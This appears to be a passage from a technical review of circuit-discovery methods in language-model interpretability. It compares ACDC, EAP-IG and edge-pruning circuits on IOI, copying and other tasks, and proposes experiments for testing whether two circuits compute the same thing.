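The 20-run experiment gave a similar pattern in Pythia-160m. On IOI, the circuits found with the penalty averaged 2,215 edges, and 39 edges appeared in all of them, compared with 50 without the penalty. Across the other tasks, the penalty left between 4 and 87 common edges. The circuits were larger than in GPT-2 small. They were also less accurate, averaging only 80% on IOI, so low overlap between them is weaker evidence of several working mechanisms. Chen and colleagues did not look for a three-edge circuit in this model, so it's unclear whether the common edges account for most of the circuits' accuracy there too.

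Head 10.7 also doesn't fit the paper's subset-sum argument well, because the argument assumes that each edge makes a fixed contribution. The head probably lowers the correct name's logit in the full model, but in the three-edge circuit it seems to raise that logit relative to the other name's.

No published reply seems to address the experiment directly. The closest is *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, published in June 2026 by Bayat Makou and colleagues, including Jingcheng Niu, who also worked on the experiment. They question whether structural differences between circuits are evidence of different mechanisms, and test this by running circuits on inputs other than the ones used to find them.

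## Tests of whether different circuits compute the same thing

IoU measures how much two circuits' edges overlap, but it doesn't show whether the circuits compute the same thing. To test this, researchers run a circuit on inputs other than the ones used to find it, remove parts of it, or swap activations between runs. Most of these experiments compare circuits for different tasks or kinds of prompt, and very few compare circuits found by different methods.

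### Cross-task faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues (2024) reasoned that if a model solves two tasks in the same way, the circuit for one should also be faithful on the other. For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They then ran each circuit on the other eight tasks and compared its faithfulness on each task with that of the task's own circuit.

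Cross-task faithfulness correlated with both node IoU (0.86) and edge IoU (0.83). These correlations were high largely because most pairs of unrelated tasks had little overlap and almost no cross-task faithfulness. At moderate overlap, IoU was a poor predictor of faithfulness. The circuits for hypernymy ("diamonds, and other") and capital–country ("Tirana, the capital of") had a node IoU of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capital–country, but the capital–country circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on hypernymy. IoU is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this difference.

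Circuit size probably explains much of this asymmetry. The hypernymy circuit was much larger than the others, and it was also moderately faithful on subject–verb agreement and on a gender bias task, which have little to do with naming categories. The full model is faithful on every task, so success on a second task is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism when the circuit is larger.

### Circuits for common and rare words

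In the copying experiment described earlier, Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control set. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the researchers tested whether this difference affected what the circuits did.

They started with the universal core, the edges that ACDC had chosen for all five datasets. They then added the edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on each band:

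transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band

A value of 1 means the added edges help equally everywhere, and a value near 0 means they help only on their own band.

| Model | Universal core's share of circuit accuracy | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 71% | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
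| Pythia-160m | 67% | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 53% | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 45% | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 14% | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by less than 3 points, so the gains didn't come only from making the circuit larger. Edges helped slightly more on their own band, by 1.6 to 2.9 points.

The paper defines band-specific edges as those that ACDC chose for only one dataset, but the results suggest that the test added other edges too. In every model, adding the edges raises accuracy on their own band by the entire difference between the universal core and the full circuit. The simplest explanation is that the test added all of a circuit's edges outside the universal core, including those shared by two, three or four datasets. If so, the high transfer efficiency mostly shows that whole circuits work on other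 bands. Edges unique to one band would still need a separate test.

The averages also don't show that circuits from rarer bands transferred better than circuits from more common ones. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92.1% of prompts from the two more common bands, but accuracy in the other direction was only 71.7%. Circuits from the rarer bands did better in all five models, by 4.7 to 20.4 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because ACDC kept more edges for rare words in the four larger models. In Pythia-1.4b, it kept 3.2% of edges for the rarest band and 2.5% for the most common.

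They also repeated the test with other ablations. Under zero ablation the small own-band advantage disappeared, from which they conclude that resampling had caused it. For the three largest models, this is weak evidence, because zero ablation left their circuits with almost no accuracy. Under mean ablation the advantage was not statistically significant in any model, but in the three largest it was 5 to 7 points, more than under resampling. Transfer efficiency in those models fell to between 66% and 84%.

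### Edges shared by most circuits

The universal core's accuracy fell steeply with model size, to 14% of the full circuit's in Pythia-1.4b. But the circuits for different bands appear to have more in common than this drop suggests. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every edge that appeared for at least three of the five datasets, they closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit in all models above 70 million parameters.

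A strict intersection loses an edge if even one run omits it. If each of five runs includes an edge with probability 0.9, the edge appears in all five only 59% of the time, but in at least three 99% of the time.

The three-of-five rule also excludes any edge that ACDC selected for only one or two datasets, so the core cannot be just a collection of separate circuits for each band. However, the control set contains words from all four bands, so an edge that matters only for the two rarer bands could still qualify by also appearing in the control circuit.

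The universal core contains most of the heads expected for a copying task. In the usual account, previous-token heads record which word came before each word. Induction heads use this record to find the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and copy it. In Pythia-1.4b, the core included all 25 heads with the induction attention pattern. The core is therefore more informative than the three-edge IOI circuit from the previous section, which probably works only because of zero ablation.

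The result also held on subject–verb agreement. Each prompt had a subject followed by a noun of the opposite number, and the model had to choose between "is" and "are". Transfer efficiency was 94 to 99% on the three bands with matched word lengths. Circuits made of edges chosen for at least three of the five datasets were on average 99.6 to 103.8% as accurate as the complete circuits, while those limited to edges chosen for all five were much less accurate. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger on this task, and the difference between transfer directions reversed in four of the five models. This supports the explanation that circuit size caused the difference between directions on the copying task.

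### Single prompts and swapped activations

Two circuits can have the same average accuracy but succeed on different prompts. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of ACDC circuits were either both right or both wrong on 78 to 93% of prompts. Their results matched slightly more often when the two circuits came from different frequency bands than when they came from the same band, which is further evidence against specialization by frequency.

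The observed agreement is less impressive than it looks, because accurate circuits often agree even if they fail for unrelated reasons. If two circuits each have accuracy p and their errors are independent, they agree on a share p² + (1 − p)² of prompts. ACDC's circuits in these models have average accuracies of 88 to 96%, so with independent errors they would agree on 79 to 92% of prompts, which is almost the same as the observed range.

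Bayat Makou and colleagues also used interchange interventions. They replaced the residual stream at the last token of one prompt with the stream from another prompt, then recorded how often the model gave the second prompt's answer. In the four larger models, this happened at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. The success rate for swaps between bands was within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for swaps within a band.

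This shows that late in the computation the model represents its answer the same way for common and rare words, but it is weaker evidence about how the model reaches that answer. The figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, the last layer in the three smallest models and one close to the end in the other two. By then, the stream at the last token probably already contains the answer, so a swap would transfer it however the model had computed it. The swaps also took place in the full model, so they don't compare one circuit with another.

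They then used Boundless DAS, which searches for the directions in an activation that carry particular information. Information about word frequency occupied only 12 to 32 dimensions, or 0.6 to 6.3% of the residual stream. They take this as evidence against separate mechanisms, but a small signal can have a large effect, and one dimension could be enough to switch between two mechanisms.

### A control with two known routes

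These negative results would mean little if the tests could not detect different mechanisms, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt determined which rule applied. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it, and the other was to ignore the rest of the context and answer from a table memorised in training.

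Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not recall, and removing the MLPs in those layers damaged recall but not copying. These six models therefore used different components for the two rules, and this was established before any circuit discovery was run.

ACDC's circuits reflected the difference:

| | Same rule, different samples | Different rules |
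|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of one circuit on the other's prompts | 99.9% | 57.7% |

The scoring compared each rule's answer with the other rule's, so guessing would give 50%. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −6%, compared with 81 to 97% in the copying experiment. All six models met the researchers' preset criteria for separate mechanisms.

The control shows that the transfer test can detect a difference as large as the one between attention and MLPs. Two routes through neighbouring attention heads would probably be harder to distinguish. The control used only the overlap and transfer tests, so it doesn't show whether the late-layer interchange test could have told the routes apart.

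These experiments varied the input, which is their main limitation for comparing discovery methods. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the frequency comparison with EAP-IG circuits, whose own-band advantage was at most 4.6 points at any size. Circuits from both methods therefore show little sign of specialization by frequency, but this doesn't establish that an ACDC circuit and an EAP-IG circuit work in the same way. The researchers did not test edge pruning or other methods that train masks.

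The circuits used in the transfer test pool token positions and treat each head or MLP as a unit, so the test could miss differences at single positions or in features inside a head.

### Name order in IOI

The evidence of different computations is better when the structure of the prompt changes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt using a method called ACC++. To find what makes a head attend to a particular token, ACC++ divides the attention score into contributions from earlier components along different directions in the residual stream. It then removes the largest contributions until the attention weight falls below a threshold, and the removed contributions become the edges of the circuit. Each edge therefore identifies both the component that sends a signal and the kind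 of signal it sends.

The IOI prompts covered 15 wordings and both name orders, ABBA (correct name first) and BABA (correct name second). In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into one group for each order, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160m, they split into smaller groups, mostly by wording.

Many signals in GPT-2 small were similar for both name orders, but those received by name mover head 9.9 differed so much that their cosine similarity was negative. In BABA prompts, several heads marked the correct name as the second item in a pair, and S-inhibition head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the last word. Head 9.9 then attended to the name that matched. In ABBA prompts, head 9.9 relied on more general signals about parallel structure.

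Franco and colleagues describe these as different mechanisms for finding the name. However, Wang and colleagues had found that S-inhibition heads carry information about the position of the repeated name. If the model represents "first" and "second" as opposite directions, a single algorithm that avoids the repeated position would produce opposite signals for the two orders. A researcher could test this by swapping the signals between an ABBA and a BABA prompt. If the model uses a single algorithm, head 9.9 should then attend to the other name.

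The descriptions of the signals are also uncertain. A language model wrote and scored them, and 63% of those for GPT-2 small passed a statistical test against random text. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce its signal.

Here the same head receives different signals, whereas the word-frequency circuits had different edges but seemed to compute the same thing. Even if two methods both included the edge from 8.6 to 9.9, that would not show which signal the edge carries.

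### Datasets that mix mechanisms

A faithful circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by deliberately mixing tasks. One mixture combined addition with entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box (a key in box D and a rose in box C, for example) and has to name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept 5% of edges:

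| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit worked on the other task, but the mixed circuit worked on both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only that the mixed circuit had high faithfulness could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

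Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as IOI with two or three people, or with letters in place of names. They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the others in the same group. Across four tasks and three models, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. For IOI in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs had circuits that transferred both ways, six had transfer in one direction and one had none.

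The seven complete failures are the best evidence of different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain everything the easier one needs, plus an extra step. Any shortfall in faithfulness also counted as a failure if it exceeded the noise from resampling the test prompts. That noise doesn't include the variation between reruns of EAP-IG, so some of the 86 one-way pairs might reflect an unstable circuit.

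Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median IoU was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts before searching for a circuit. They cluster prompts by the edges that have high attribution scores. Clustering separated different tasks, and it separated the two variants in all seven pairs with no transfer. In four of these seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two with random grouping. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Because clustering depends on the attribution scores, it could miss a difference in components that EAP-IG scores too low.

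Comparisons between methods can be misleading if two algorithms keep different parts of a mixture. On a dataset with both IOI name orders, for example, one circuit could work better on ABBA prompts and the other on BABA prompts, even if their average faithfulness is the same.

### Comparing an ACDC circuit with an edge-pruning circuit

No published study appears to have run these tests on an ACDC circuit and an edge-pruning circuit for IOI. The closest experiments made other comparisons:

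| Test | Closest experiment |
|---|---|
| Run on new prompts | Circuits for different tasks, task variants or word frequencies |
| Union | ACDC circuits from different samples |
| Intersection | Circuits for different word frequencies, and repeated DiscoGP runs on IOI |
| Removal from the full model | Circuits for different tasks |
| Agreement on single prompts | ACDC circuits for different word frequencies |
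| Interchange | The full model on words of different frequencies |

The hybrid method of Gu and colleagues gives some functional evidence across methods, because the edges that remained after EAP's first step still contained a working edge-pruning circuit. But it doesn't show how either method's usual final circuit works.

A direct comparison could start with five runs of each method, using shuffled head orders for ACDC and different seeds for edge pruning. Both methods can use KL divergence and resample ablation on the same graph and prompts. The researcher would adjust each method's settings until the circuits had about the same normalised faithfulness, such as 0.85, on prompts that neither method had seen. Every test below would also compare two runs of the same method, to show how much difference to expect from a rerun alone.

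A researcher who chose two circuits for their faithfulness on ordinary IOI prompts would learn more by testing them on ABBA and BABA prompts separately, then on three-person prompts and prompts with letters for names. If one circuit failed on a variant where the other succeeded, the circuits would differ in a way that their average faithfulness did not show. Similar failures would suggest a shared computation, though both circuits might fail simply because the variant is too hard for any small circuit.

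If an ACDC circuit and an edge-pruning circuit each have useful edges that the other lacks, their union should be more faithful than either circuit alone. This improvement suggests a difference between the methods only if it is larger than the improvement from combining two circuits found by the same method. Adding as many random edges to one circuit as the union adds would control for size.

**Intersection.** The intersection of one run from each method could fail only because the two runs kept different duplicates. A better test would take the edges that appear in at least three of each method's five runs, then intersect the two sets. The resulting circuit should preserve the logit difference under both resample and mean ablation. High accuracy under zero ablation would not be enough, because the three-edge circuit also does well on that measure. Transfer efficiency is uninformative for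 a single pair of circuits, because adding ACDC's remaining edges to the intersection restores the ACDC circuit.

**Removal.** The researcher would remove ACDC's unshared edges from the full model, then edge pruning's, then both sets together. If d is the resulting drop in logit difference,

interaction = d(both) − d(ACDC only) − d(edge pruning only)

For example, if removing either set alone lowers performance by 0.2 and removing both lowers it by 2.5, the interaction is 2.1. A large positive value means each set can compensate for the other's removal, though not necessarily in the same way.

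Removing the shared edges needs a different control, because those edges may matter for almost any task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. They also split pairs of circuits into shared and unshared parts. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition, while removing an unshared part usually harmed other tasks at least as much as its own.

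In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Li and Subramani conclude that shared components need not mean a shared algorithm. A researcher should therefore remove the shared IOI edges and measure the effect on both IOI and an unrelated task, such as greater-than. If the model fails at both, the edges probably serve a general function, and their presence in both IOI circuits is little evidence of how either circuit finds the name.

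The same study found that changing the method could alter a circuit more than changing the task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56, while circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and relevance patching had an IoU of 0.23. Relevance patching replaces EAP's gradient with a different backward signal.

**Single prompts.** Two accurate circuits will agree on most right answers, so that agreement is weak evidence that they compute the same thing. Comparing their logit differences on each prompt would give more information. Both circuits' logit differences will tend to follow the full model's, so the researcher should first subtract the full model's logit difference from each circuit's. If the remaining errors are strongly correlated, the circuits tend to depart from the model on the same prompts and in the same direction.

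**Interchange.** The swap should happen before the circuit has chosen an answer. One suitable place is the query input of name mover 9.9 at the last word, if both circuits include it. Consider these two prompts:

- "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

Both prompts introduce the names in the same order, but the correct answer is "Mary" for the first and "John" for the second. Within each circuit, the researcher would run the second prompt, record the query input to head 9.9, and insert it while running the first. If this input controls which name the head attends to, the head's attention should shift from "Mary" to "John". The final answer may not change if other name movers are active, so the researcher should measure attention as well as logits.

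The next step would be to insert the signal from the ACDC circuit into the edge-pruning circuit, and vice versa. If these swaps redirect attention as reliably as swaps within one circuit, the two circuits use the same kind of signal at that point, even if different edges produced it. If swaps work only within each circuit, the circuits probably represent the information differently. Repeating the test with BABA prompts would show whether the result depends on name order.
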